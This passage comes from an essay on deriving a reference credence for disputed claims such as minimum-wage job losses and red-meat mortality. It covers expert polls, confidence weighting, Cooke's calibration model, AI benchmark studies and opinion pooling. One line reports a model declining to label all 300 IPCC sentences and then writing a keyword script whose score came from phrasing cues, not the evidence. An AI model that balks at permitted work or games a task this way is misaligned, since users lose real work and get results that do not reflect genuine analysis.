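Agreement rose from 26% to 45% between 2015 and 2021, but the 2021 statement dropped "substantially" and added "in many states", so the rise doesn't show that economists became more pessimistic. Judith Chevalier of Yale pointed out the missing word in her 2021 comment to the Clark Center, and added that no existing study could rule out some effect on employment. Richard Schmalensee of MIT consistently accepted what Section 2 calls the weak version of the jobs claim and doubted the strong one. In 2013 he thought there would surely be some effect but that "noticeably" went too far. In the Clark Center's 2015 poll he wrote "Lower, probably; substantially lower, not clear at all", and in 2021 he again expected some effect, though not clearly a large one.

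Other members complained that they couldn't tell what they were voting on. Banerjee asked in 2021 whether doubling wages and losing 1% of jobs would count as a yes or a no, and over what period. In 2015 William Nordhaus of Yale estimated a fall of perhaps 1–2%, but he couldn't tell from the statement whether that was "substantial". Since September 2022 the center has used only two words for the size of an effect, "measurable" when its direction is clear and "substantial" when it is large enough to matter for the behaviour in question. These correspond roughly to the weak and strong versions, though neither has a numerical threshold.

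Journalists have treated the differently worded polls as a trend. Bloomberg, as FEE quotes it, compared the 26% who agreed in 2015 with the 90% of American Economic Association members who had agreed in 1978 that minimum wages substantially reduce low-wage employment. Freakonomics, a radio show, dates that survey to 1976 and describes the question without the word "substantially". FEE objected that Bloomberg had reported the 45% who agreed in 2021 without the 14% who disagreed. FEE then dropped the uncertain members and reported that 76% of those with a definite answer expected job losses. The arithmetic is correct (45 out of 59), but it leaves out the third of the panel who thought the evidence didn't settle the matter. Someone with the opposite politics could report, just as accurately, that more than half the panel did not agree.

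### What confidence weighting does

The center's second set of percentages counts each vote in proportion to the member's confidence. Suppose that of ten experts, four agree at confidence 5, three disagree at 8 and three are uncertain at 4:

| Answer | Experts | Confidence | Experts × confidence | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 4 | 5 | 20 | 40% | 36% |
| Disagree | 3 | 8 | 24 | 30% | 43% |
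| Uncertain | 3 | 4 | 12 | 30% | 21% |

"Agree" led before weighting and "disagree" leads after it, though nobody changed their mind.

Weighting seldom changes the results of real polls that much. In 2013 the weighted result was 40% agree, 38% disagree and 22% uncertain. Agreement was six points higher than in the unweighted result, mostly because the weighted figures leave out the four of 38 members who had no opinion or didn't answer. Of the other 34, 13 agreed (38%), 12 disagreed (35%) and nine were uncertain (26%). Weighting itself therefore added about two points to "agree" and three to "disagree", and took four or five from "uncertain".

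Weighting votes by confidence systematically reduces the influence of "uncertain" answers. A blogger who collected thousands of the panel's votes (pstblog, 2016) found a mean confidence of 4.3 for "uncertain", about 5.5 for "agree" and "disagree", and about 8 for the two "strongly" answers. He suggested that people may find it odd to call themselves confidently uncertain. Confidence was also higher for votes further from the panel's median, although the most extreme group contained only 25 of the 7,024 votes. Weighting therefore makes a panel look more decided than it is and gives outliers slightly more influence.

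When experts dispute how strong the evidence is, weighting their credences by confidence favors those who think it is strong. Suppose five economists read the studies as strong evidence of job loss, put the claim at 0.9 and rate their confidence at 8. Five others read the same studies as weak evidence, stay at 0.5 and rate their confidence at 4. The plain average is 0.70 and the weighted average is 0.77. The second group has less influence because it thinks the evidence is weak, and it may be right.

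There is a reasonable case for weighting survey answers by confidence. Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl, two economists at San Diego quoted by pstblog, report that panel members were much more confident on topics they were experts in and on topics with a large literature, so weighting would shift influence towards people who know more. But they also link confidence to being a man, having worked in Washington and holding a doctorate from Chicago or MIT, none of which is evidence about the minimum wage. The blogger found much less of this in the later data, where confidence averaged 5.9 for men and 5.7 for women.

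### Why a share of experts is not a credence

Panels in which 60 of 100 experts agree with a claim can have very different average credences. If those who agree put the claim at 0.55 and the rest put it at 0.45, the average is 0.51. If everyone is nearly sure, at 0.95 and 0.05, it is 0.59. If those who agree are nearly sure and the rest are only mildly doubtful (0.95 and 0.45), it is 0.75. If those who agree are barely persuaded and the rest are nearly sure the claim is false (0.55 and 0.05), it is 0.35. All four panels would produce the headline "60% of experts agree", which a reader could easily take for a 60% chance that the claim is true.

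An expert's confidence rating can't be read as a credence. An "agree" at confidence 3 can't mean a credence of 0.3, since the expert would then have disagreed. The blogger tried ranking the votes on a single scale, with the least confident "strongly agree" one step above the most confident "agree", but admitted he wasn't sure this assumption was safe. Even if it is, the ranking only puts the votes in order and doesn't assign them probabilities.

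The average credence implied by the 2021 poll depends on what probabilities the answers stand for. If "uncertain" means 0.5, the panel's average is 0.53 when "agree" and "disagree" mean 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.65 when they mean 0.95 and 0.05. But some members who voted "uncertain" may have thought job losses quite likely and doubted only the words "in many states". If "uncertain" means 0.7, the two averages rise to 0.61 and 0.72. The poll is therefore compatible with anything from almost no lean either way to a fairly confident yes.

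It would be simpler to ask for numbers. For *Why do Economists Disagree About Policy?*, specialists in labour and public economics at 40 leading American research universities gave best estimates and 95% confidence intervals for economic quantities. Fitting a bell curve to such answers turns them into credences. If an economist's best estimate of the own-wage elasticity is −0.1 and her interval runs from −0.5 to +0.3, her credence is 0.69 in the weak version of the jobs claim and 0.07 in the strong one. Organisers could also ask how likely she thought the claim was on theory alone, before any of the studies. The change in log-odds between her two answers is the weight she gives the literature, so the survey would measure the dispute about confidence.

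### Cooke's classical model

Experts are often too sure of their estimates, so a survey that asks for ranges needs a way to check those ranges. The best-developed method is the classical model of structured expert judgement, which Roger Cooke set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions whose answers the organisers know, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers that she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

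These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Call those shares pᵢ, and let sᵢ be the shares that the bins actually caught over N test questions. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss by at least this much through luck:

- mismatch: D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)
- calibration score: the chance that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2ND

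An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score that rewards narrow ones. This score is the average over all questions of Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the plausible scale that bin i covers. An expert's weight is her calibration score times her information score, or zero if her calibration falls below a cut-off.

Two invented experts each answer ten test questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Expert A typically answers with 30, 50 and 70, and expert B with 45, 50 and 55.

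| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Weight before cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 |
| A, with one answer in a different bin | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

B's ranges are much narrower, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them, so she ends with less than a hundredth of A's weight and would normally get none. The Chicago panel's weighting would probably have favored B, since it relies on experts' own stated confidence, whereas Cooke's model tests that confidence against the true answers. But in the last row, one answer in a different bin cuts A's weight by nearly two-thirds, and with only ten questions that could easily happen by chance.

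Cooke and his colleagues have reanalyzed dozens of completed studies to compare performance weights with equal weights. Performance weights nearly always do better on the test questions used to set them, but this proves little because the weights were based on those same answers. A fairer comparison sets the weights from some of the test questions and scores the combination on the others. Performance weights still usually do better, but by a smaller margin. The gain comes mainly from narrower ranges, and the weighted combination can be somewhat worse calibrated than the plain average. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, argued in 2008 that the advantage on held-back questions was not clearly established, and the size of that advantage has been the main point in dispute since.

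For the jobs claim, the more serious problem is finding test questions. Organisers could ask experts to forecast next year's restaurant employment in Ohio and check their answers against government figures. But that takes a different skill from estimating what employment would have been without a minimum-wage rise, which nobody ever observes. Asking experts to predict the result of an unreleased study comes closer, but an expert who shares the study's bad assumption will predict it very well. Organisers could therefore use performance weights to identify economists whose ranges are far too narrow, which is useful, but not to determine whether Neumark or Dube is right about dividing jobs by population.

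### Who counts as an expert

In his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers the related problem of how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: each expert's arguments, including replies to the rival; agreement from other experts; assessments by people able to judge expertise, including credentials; the experts' interests and biases; and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these, and Cooke's test questions are in effect a way to produce them.

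A poll supplies agreement from other experts, but Goldman warns that additional experts add little if they would have agreed with the first one whether or not he was right. In his 2013 comment to the Clark Center, Michael Greenstone called the evidence of no employment effect pretty decisive and cited a paper by Dube and two colleagues. If five panel members vote on the strength of that paper, their votes are closer to one opinion than five. In the same poll, Joseph Altonji read the weight of the evidence as showing a small negative effect. An outsider learns more from members who have read the literature separately and still differ than from members who repeat it.

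Most members of the Chicago panel are generalists on this subject, so they have less to lose if a favoured method fails, but they may not have read the newest studies. In the European panel's poll on the same 2021 statement, also on the Clark Center's site, ten of 48 members didn't answer, including Christopher Pissarides, who shared a Nobel prize for work on labour markets. Carol Propper of Imperial College London wrote that she didn't know enough about wage levels and employment patterns. Specialists know the studies better, but in this field they are often parties to the dispute. A sensible panel would include both groups and report their answers separately, so that readers could see any difference.

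Whoever picks the experts can steer the result. The Employment Policies Institute, which campaigns against large minimum-wage rises (the similarly named Economic Policy Institute favours them), surveyed economists in 2022 and found that 62% opposed a $15 federal minimum. Of those surveyed, 69% worked mainly on labour and 81% worked for academic institutions, so on paper they were more specialised than the Chicago panel. The Institute published another survey in 2026, which Fox News reported in *Economists warn $30 minimum wage could kill jobs, spike prices*. OK Business Voice's *Survey* (2026) appears to describe the same survey. It says 69% thought a minimum of up to $15 would make it harder for small firms to stay in business, and 71% expected more automation. These answers don't give a credence in the jobs claim, because small firms can close while larger ones hire, and the 2022 question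 was about policy.

Even a neutral organiser can word a question badly. In *Minimum Wage*, a 2024 poll of Ohio economists on whether a $15 state minimum would significantly increase unemployment, Jonathan Andreas of Bluffton University answered "uncertain" with confidence 6. He noted that unemployment can rise without any job losses because higher pay leads more people to look for work.

### Economists' politics and values

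Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, tested the Chicago panel for ideology. They found broad consensus, especially where the literature was large, and no sign of liberal and conservative camps. Sex was the only personal characteristic that mattered, and men were slightly more likely to express an opinion. These findings are reassuring, but less so for disputes about confidence, because the initial definition of consensus was lenient. On one question about the Federal Reserve, 41% of members were uncertain and 54% disagreed or strongly disagreed, which counted as consensus because nobody agreed.

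Later work is less favourable. pstblog reports that Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy found institutional and political bias in the panel's answers, which they attributed more to hiring than to training. They also suspected that organisers who want to display consensus may choose uncontroversial questions. Bet On It's blog post *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias* argues that the panel's answers on the Obama stimulus look like those of any group, expert or not, with two Democrats for every Republican. That is a fair worry about policies in the news, but a match with partisan opinion doesn't prove bias, since one party's voters may happen to be right.

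*Why do Economists Disagree About Policy?* found that specialists' positions on policy were more closely related to their values than to their estimates of economic quantities or their party. A survey that asks for estimates should therefore pick up less of the experts' values than one that asks what the government ought to do. The 2013 Chicago poll asked both kinds of question. Members split almost evenly on whether a $9 minimum wage would make jobs noticeably harder to find, yet 47% thought it desirable on balance and 11% didn't. A system that based its credence in job loss on the desirability vote would have been badly wrong.

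### A survey for the meat claim

Nutrition doesn't seem to have a standing panel like Chicago's. The NutriRECS vote is no substitute, because its panel voted on advice and had already discussed the evidence together.

A usable survey would take the claim as worded in Section 2 and ask each expert to estimate a ratio, which is deaths over ten years among adults who eat three fewer servings a week divided by deaths if the same adults had carried on as before. Suppose an epidemiologist answers 0.97, with a 5% chance that the ratio is below 0.93 and a 5% chance that it is above 1.01. Fitting a bell curve to her answers on a logarithmic scale gives her a credence of 0.89 in any reduction in deaths and 0.20 in a reduction of at least 5%.

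The survey should then ask about confounding, specifically what the cohort studies would have shown if eating meat had no effect. The answers would supply the figure for bias that the dispute over the 2019 reviews lacked. An expert who says 0.94 thinks the healthier habits of people who eat little meat explain nearly all of the observed 0.93, while one who says 0.99 thinks they explain hardly any of it. Organisers would have to invite statisticians and people who run diet trials, as well as the epidemiologists whose cohorts are in question, and publish how many in each group declined.

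### Whether a survey should set the credence

None of the existing surveys should set the reference credence for either running claim. The Chicago poll closest to the jobs claim is the oldest, from 2013. The rise from $7.25 to $9 is 24%, inside the 10–25% range, while a rise to $15 would have more than doubled the federal minimum. Several panel members said in 2015 and 2021 that we can learn little about an increase that large from studies of small ones. But the 2013 poll predates much of the research in Dube and Zipperer's collection, it concerns a national rise, and its answers depend on the word "noticeably". It can still serve as a check, since an AI system that put the strong version at 0.9 would have to explain why it differed so much from a panel that could barely agree on a noticeable effect.

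A purpose-built survey could do more, and it suits cases where the missing number is a judgement that can't be calculated from the studies, as with shared bias in the minimum-wage studies or confounding in the meat cohorts. For the jobs claim, the organisers should agree the wording with both camps, as in Section 2, and ask separately about the average effect and the effect in a new state. They should publish every answer with the list of people invited, and repeat the survey when a paper like Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's appears. If the credences cluster around 0.3 and 0.8, the reference credence should be a range that includes both clusters, because the average of about 0.55 might be a credence no expert holds.

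Such a survey would also have problems that the Chicago panel mostly escapes. Experts who know that an AI system will repeat the result to millions of people have a reason to distort their answers. Test questions don't detect this, because an expert can answer them honestly and exaggerate only on the question that matters. Publishing the experts' names helps a little. Organisers should also find out which experts consulted an AI system before answering, because a credence that came from the system would otherwise be fed back to it as an independent expert's opinion.

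## The model's own reading of the evidence as the source

An expert who takes her credence from an AI system adds nothing to a survey, but the system's own figure might still be worth having. Under this proposal, the model would read the studies on a claim, weigh them and state a probability, even if it differs from what an expert body has published. Anthropic's guidelines for its Claude models already allow this.

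A model's "reading" of the evidence can mean that it answers from memory of patterns in its training text, searches for what other people have concluded and repeats that, or works through the studies themselves. A user who sees "0.7" can't tell which of these happened, and the experiments described below test different ones.

### Why let the model judge

The most obvious advantage is speed. The Chicago panel's latest poll on the minimum wage appears to date from 2021, while a model could have reread the literature on the day Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez published their paper in June 2026. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system that finds studies, extracts their results and pools them. Its pooled estimate came within 0.12 of a published meta-analysis on Hedges' g, which measures effects in standard deviations. That gap isn't trivial, since researchers often call 0.2 a small effect, and most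 of it arose because the system retrieved different studies. The proposed use is a cautious one, in which the system keeps existing meta-analyses up to date with methods that have already passed peer review, so it would follow the disputed choices already made in them.

A model's reading could also be less open to political influence than an institution's. For example, the new US dietary guidelines of January 2026 would not have changed the credences of a system that weighed the cohort studies itself.

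The last advantage is that one method can cover every topic. Climate panels, medical panels and cancer agencies all use different scales, and economists have no official panel on the minimum wage. A model can state a probability for all of these subjects. It can also easily repeat the calculation under someone else's assumptions, for example by pooling the minimum-wage studies using Dube and Zipperer's rule for which studies to include, and then using Neumark and Shirley's.

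### Why not

The model's reading is hard to check because a bare "0.7" doesn't show which evidence it rests on. Critics of the 2019 meat reviews, by contrast, could point to the Women's Health Initiative and explain why it shouldn't have dominated the trial evidence. Asking the model for its reasons helps less than it seems to, because the explanation is more generated text and may not describe what produced the number.

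The model's reading may also repeat the slant of its training data. If newspapers and blogs have repeated one camp's summary of the minimum-wage literature more often than the other's, a model that answers from memory may give the more common summary without any sign of where it came from.

Finally, the developer gains influence that outsiders can't see. Anyone can look up who sat on the NutriRECS panel and how they voted. The people who choose a model's training text and decide which answers to reward may shift its credence on the jobs claim without announcing it or even noticing.

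### Predicting what economists found

The worry about slant can be tested. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) started from 10,490 findings in leading economics and finance journals, each recorded as a treatment, an outcome and the direction of the effect (up, down, no significant effect, or mixed). Four language models, which did not see the results, labelled the direction that a supporter of government intervention would expect and the direction that a supporter of markets would expect. The two expected directions differed for 1,056 findings. The models' instructions gave the effect of a minimum wage on employment as an example of such a difference.

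The published result matched one side's expectation in 878 of the contested cases, the intervention side's in 507 and the market side's in 371. Lee and colleagues then gave 20 models each study's setting, treatment and outcome and asked for the direction of the effect.

| Models | Correct when the result fits intervention | Correct when the result fits markets | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 |
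| Average of 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6% | 55.8% | +12.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 |

Seventeen of the 20 models did better when the result favored the intervention side. When Lee and colleagues compared findings of similar difficulty, the average gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. The gap also persisted under five other wordings of the prompt.

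Still, the gap overstates the bias. A program that knew no economics and picked the intervention side at random 57.7% of the time, matching that side's share of the 878 results, would be right on 57.7% of the intervention findings and 42.3% of the market findings, a gap of 15 points. Any forecaster who relies on base rates will do better on the more common kind of result. When the models picked either side, they picked intervention 59.5% of the time, close to its published share. That share could reflect how economies work or which results journals tend to print, and Lee and colleagues accept that selective publication may have skewed their benchmark.

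The differences between models are more troubling for a reference credence. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are 16 points apart, though they come from the same company. The most recent releases in the test moved towards the market side, so a credence taken from memory could change when the developer updates its model, even if no economist had published anything new. Training after the initial stage also affects the gap. The researchers compared the raw versions of two of Alibaba's Qwen models with the versions tuned to follow instructions. The tuning made both models more accurate overall but, presumably unintentionally, widened the gap from 11.5 to 16.4 points in the larger model and from 9.9 to 20.3 in the smaller one.

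We can't use the study to set the credence in the jobs claim, because the models gave only a direction, not a probability, and an answer counts as correct if it matches what one paper found in one setting. The benchmark could include both a study by Dube that finds no effect and one by Neumark that finds job losses, and treat both findings as correct. This kind of test can show whether a model leans one way, but its score wouldn't help economists who disagree about how much weight to give those two papers.

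### Matching the labels of expert panels

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth tested models directly on confidence in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025). They took 300 sentences from the IPCC's sixth assessment, hid each one's confidence label, and asked models to restore it. With four possible labels, from "low" to "very high", random guessing would score 25%. Three college-educated people without climate training scored 36.2%. The best model without search, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 48.7%, and a much smaller model trained on other sentences from the same reports scored 53.7%.

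OpenAI's o3 declined to label all 300 sentences at once. When prompted further, it wrote a short script that looked for words associated with each confidence level, such as "suggest" for medium confidence. The script scored 40.7%. Some of the success on this task must therefore come from the panel's phrasing, which is not evidence about the climate.

The paper focuses mainly on reasoning, the text that newer models write before answering. The researchers varied how many tokens (word fragments) of reasoning Gemini 2.5 Flash could produce and repeated the test on 1,053 substances and exposures that IARC has classified for cancer risk.

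| Condition | Climate labels | Cancer labels |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 41.7% | 66.9% |
| Best short reasoning (64–192 tokens) | 45.0% | – |
| 768 tokens | 35.7% | – |
| Maximum (24,576 tokens) | 41.7% | 62.2% |
| With web search | 88.3% | – |

Longer reasoning also pushed the labels upwards. On the climate sentences, Flash's average overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3% as its reasoning allowance grew from zero to 384 tokens. But more reasoning didn't consistently hurt accuracy, which was the same at the maximum allowance as with no reasoning. With 300 sentences, each accuracy score has a standard error of nearly three points, so the early gain may be luck, but the drop to 35.7% probably isn't.

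Search made by far the biggest difference, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 89.3% with it. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But they don't report excluding the IPCC's own reports, which contain the labels, from the search results. A model that found the original sentence with "(medium confidence)" at the end could copy the label without weighing the evidence.

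Even an accurate 89% score would not settle a dispute about confidence, because it measures agreement with a panel. On red meat, IARC says "probably carcinogenic" and NutriRECS says "low certainty". A model could match either panel perfectly without showing that the panel was right. The test can establish whether a model understands how a given panel uses its words, which is useful for translating panel statements.

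Models may lack even that skill when they have to grade the evidence from a single sentence. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, 22 open models rated the evidence for medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low, and their median accuracy was 22.2%. Always answering "low" would have scored about 49%. The test was harsh because the models saw only the claim and none of the studies, and none of them was a frontier model. Still, the result suggests that an operator shouldn't ask a model "how strong is the evidence for this?" and trust its rating.

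### Reviewing a literature from start to finish

In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) had language models redo 86 meta-analyses from the Nature group of journals, using a collection of 140,585 article records. The best system's final list contained 51.2% of the studies the original reviewers included. Finding the studies was the easier part, since the best search method placed 91.7% of them among its top 200 candidates. Even when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received only the correct studies, its report listed just 48.0% of them. Across all the systems, the direction of the conclusion (positive, negative or mixed) matched the published one in 51–62% of cases.

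These figures may be a little unfair, because a report may draw on studies it doesn't list. But much of the argument over the jobs claim is about which studies to include, and both pairs of rival reviewers can at least state their rule for including them. A model that drops half of the eligible studies is applying a rule that nobody has written down.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRigor*, got better results by giving the model less freedom. In their system, the model interprets the evidence, while ordinary software does the arithmetic and applies fixed rules. They tested it on 100 analyses, using the five GRADE judgements that can lower the certainty rating of a body of evidence, such as whether the results are imprecise. The system matched the reference answers on 80.2% of these judgements, compared with 62.2% for Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent. It got the total number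 of downgrades right in 55% of the analyses, compared with 45% for Codex. The two people who wrote the reference answers had agreed on 94.5% of their labels before discussing the rest. When the researchers had the model apply the fixed rules itself, the system's agreement with the reference answers fell from 80.2% to 68.8%.

They also traced a typical error. A general-purpose agent reviewing a trial of a stroke treatment needed the number of patients who had died within 90 days (68 of 177 in the treated group), but entered the trial's count of deaths in hospital (42 of 178). Dube and Zipperer accuse Neumark and Shirley of a similar mix-up with elasticities, so people make this mistake too, but a rival can usually inspect a human reviewer's table.

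Newer models will probably narrow these gaps. But even a model that agreed perfectly with GRADE would rate the evidence from the meat cohorts "low" or "very low", and Qian and colleagues would object to the model for the same reasons they objected to the panel.

### Weighing results as they arrive

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* reports the experiment closest to the proposal, because it scores probabilities against measurements that the model hasn't seen. It covers gene activity in cancer cells treated with drugs, genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits. Each case has a hypothesis, such as that a particular drug lowers a gene's activity in one type of cell. The model receives up to 16 related experimental results and gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. The answer comes from a held-out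 experiment that tested the hypothesis directly.

Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the supported one the higher probability about 75% and 74% of the time, respectively. But the probabilities themselves were poor. The study measured them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), where lower is better. Half of the hypotheses were true by design, and always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. Neither model did significantly better than that.

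A model can rank hypotheses well and still score this badly. If it gave every true hypothesis 0.3 and every false one 0.1, its ranking would be perfect, but its Brier score would be (0.7² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.25. The actual models' probabilities were also too low on average. Telling the models that half the hypotheses were true modestly improved their calibration but worsened their ranking.

They also overreacted to single results. The study compares how far each new result moved a model's log-odds with how far it should have moved them, judging by how the hypotheses turned out. A slope of 1 means the updates were the right size. An untrained open model had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large, and the two frontier models had slopes between 0.13 and 0.89. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a model that moved from 0.50 to 0.88 on reading a new minimum-wage paper should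 have moved only to 0.73.

Training on cases with known outcomes fixed much of this. An open model rewarded for accurate probabilities reached a slope of 0.89, and another version of it had a Brier score of 0.177. But when the researchers trained on two of the biological fields and tested on the third, the model kept only 26% to 70% of its performance, depending on the field. It still used roughly the right range of probabilities but had lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were better. If that ability carries over so poorly from one field of biology to another, a good record in biology is weak evidence of how well a model would judge claims in labour economics.

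When the models disagreed with expert biologists about which evidence was relevant, they tended to disagree in the same way. In the genetics cases, for example, all of them gave too much weight to indirect evidence. So if three models check the jobs claim and agree, that may be closer to one opinion than to three.

This study shows that researchers can measure and improve how a model weighs evidence, but it doesn't test the judgments that divide economists. Its evidence came as tidy summaries of experiments, and a numerical threshold decided whether each hypothesis held. Nobody had to judge whether a comparison group was sound or whether journals had left unwelcome results unpublished. The jobs claim also has no held-out experiment to settle it.

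### When a model's reading should count

No system described here is qualified to set the credence for either running claim. A model's reading of the evidence should count as a source when it meets four conditions.

The developer must publish the reading, including the studies, the model version, the date, and the change in log-odds from each step. The table does this for the weak version of the jobs claim, taken as an average effect, with the illustrative figures from Section 4.

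| Step | Change in log-odds | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Start with no leaning | – | 0.50 |
| Pool the published studies (−0.13, standard error 0.04) | +7.5 | 0.999 |
| Allow for an error of about 0.15 that the studies share | −6.1 | 0.80 |
| Halve the estimate for publication bias (standard error 0.06) | −0.7 | 0.66 |

When the reading is laid out like this, Neumark and Dube can dispute specific parts of it. The layout also shows that the credence depends mostly on the third row, a judgement about shared error that none of the experiments tested. For the meat claim, the corresponding row is the allowance for the healthier habits of people who eat less meat.

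The reading must also be repeatable. Outsiders should be able to run the same model on the same studies many times, varying the order of the studies, because the biology experiment found that order affected the result. When the developer releases a new model, it should run the old and new versions on identical studies. Any difference is then due to the model, and the developer should report it separately from changes caused by new research.

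The model must give a claim the same credence under opposite prompts. The simplest check is to ask how likely the claim is to be true and, in a separate conversation, how likely it is to be false. If the answers are 0.70 and 0.45, the second implies a credence of 0.55, so together they support at most a range from 0.55 to 0.70. The developer should also try prompts written by each camp. In the economics study, Qwen 3-14B was right on 66% of market-friendly findings after seeing one market-friendly example and on 48% after an intervention-friendly one, though the two sets of findings weren't identical. Passing these checks rules out instability but not a steady bias. Tests of the written answer should cover whether a figure holds when a user argues with it.

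Only scoring can catch a steady bias, so the model needs a record on questions that were later resolved, in the same field as the claim. For economics, these could be the results of preregistered studies, with the forecasts locked before anyone sees the data. The record has to be fairly long. If a model has given 85 claims a credence of 0.7, luck alone will typically move the share that come true by about five percentage points, so it takes roughly that many to notice that only 60% of the claims it rates at 0.7 come true. A good record would still leave the shared-error row untested, as it would for the human forecasters in Section 5.

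## Combining sources that disagree

Suppose a developer has three credences for the weak version of the jobs claim, that minimum-wage rises lead to some job losses on average. A meta-analysis gives 0.95, an expert survey gives 0.55 and a model's published reading of the studies gives 0.70. These numbers are invented, though each is close to a figure from an earlier section. The obvious way to combine them into one reference credence is to average them.

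### Two ways to average

Statisticians mostly use two averages, and they call either one "pooling". The linear average multiplies each credence by a weight and adds up the results, with weights that sum to 1:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

With equal weights, this gives (0.95 + 0.55 + 0.70)/3 = 0.73.

The geometric mean of odds (also called logarithmic pooling) converts each credence to odds, p/(1 − p), and takes the geometric mean of those. This is the same as averaging the log-odds:

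logit(p) = w₁ logit(p₁) + w₂ logit(p₂) + … + wₙ logit(pₙ)

The three credences have odds of 19, 1.22 and 2.33. The cube root of their product, 54.2, is 3.78, which corresponds to a credence of 0.79. This is higher than 0.73 because the log-odds scale stretches out near 0 and 1, which gives the meta-analysis more influence.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real-world data, and that plain linear averages often beat more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit. However, researchers can only make such comparisons on questions with known answers, and the jobs claim will never have a known answer.

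### Where each average goes wrong

The geometric mean of odds is vulnerable to a single overconfident source. The formula in Section 4 gave the jobs claim a credence of 0.999 before any allowance for shared error. Replacing 0.95 with 0.999 raises the linear average only from 0.73 to 0.75, but it raises the geometric mean from 0.79 to 0.93. If one source assigns the claim a credence of 1, the geometric mean is also 1, whatever the other sources say. This sensitivity is useful when the extreme source knows something, but it is a serious problem when that source has ignored a bias.

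With a linear average, the result depends on whether the developer averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a new study should lower everyone's log-odds by 1. If the developer updates the three credences and then averages them, the result is 0.55. If it averages first, the result is 0.50. The geometric mean gives 0.58 in either order. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, point out that when the order matters, someone can influence the result by choosing when to release information.

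The geometric mean has a similar weakness about how finely one divides the claim. Here are two invented sources that spread their credence over three possible sizes of the own-wage elasticity:

| Elasticity | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.4 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Between −0.4 and 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Above 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If we ask only whether the elasticity is below zero, the two sources' credences are 0.95 and 0.55. Pooling these geometrically gives 0.83. Pooling all three rows geometrically, rescaling them to sum to 1 and adding the first two gives 0.79. The linear average is 0.75 both ways. So the geometric mean lets whoever drafts the question shift the answer by splitting a category, which is another form of the rigged wording in Section 2.

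*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula avoids both problems. It also notes that the statistician Dennis Lindley and others thought these tests misguided, because a pooled credence isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one. Their objection seems philosophically right, but it doesn't help a developer much, since the developer will have to update the figure every time a study comes out.

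Weights that change from claim to claim can also break the laws of probability, as Dietrich and List show. For example, a system might trust the survey more on the strong version of the jobs claim and the meta-analysis more on the weak one. If the strong version then took 0.50 from one source and the weak version took 0.45 from another, the system would rate large job losses as more likely than any job losses at all.

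*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes one argument for the linear average and one for the geometric mean. If every source is consistent, any non-linear aggregate has an alternative that every source expects to be more accurate. However, the linear average usually passes on a source's inconsistency, while the geometric mean removes it by rescaling. A model that gives a claim 0.70 and its opposite 0.45, as in Section 6, is inconsistent.

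Whether to average probabilities or log-odds depends on why the sources differ. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, and averaging the log-odds gives 3.2%. If she thinks exactly one expert has the right model of the problem, and each is equally likely to be that expert, her probability is half of 10% plus half of 1%, or 5.5%. Neumark and Dube can't both be right about whether to divide jobs by population, so a developer that can't tell who is right should average the probabilities that follow from each method. Averaging log-odds is better when several people have judged the same evidence and nobody has made an identifiable mistake.

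### Counting the same evidence twice

If three sources all give 0.75, both averages are 0.75, which would be too cautious if the sources had separate evidence. Dietrich and List imagine a climate panel whose members all reach 0.9 from private information. They argue that the panel should go above 0.9, because together the members know more than any one of them. Someone who started at 0.5 and has three independent sources at 0.75 should multiply the sources' odds and end at 0.96.

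The sources on the jobs claim are nowhere near independent. The surveyed economists have read the meta-analyses, panels rely on both, and the model's training text contains all of it. Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, gives a correction. Let s be the credence that the shared evidence supports by itself. Then

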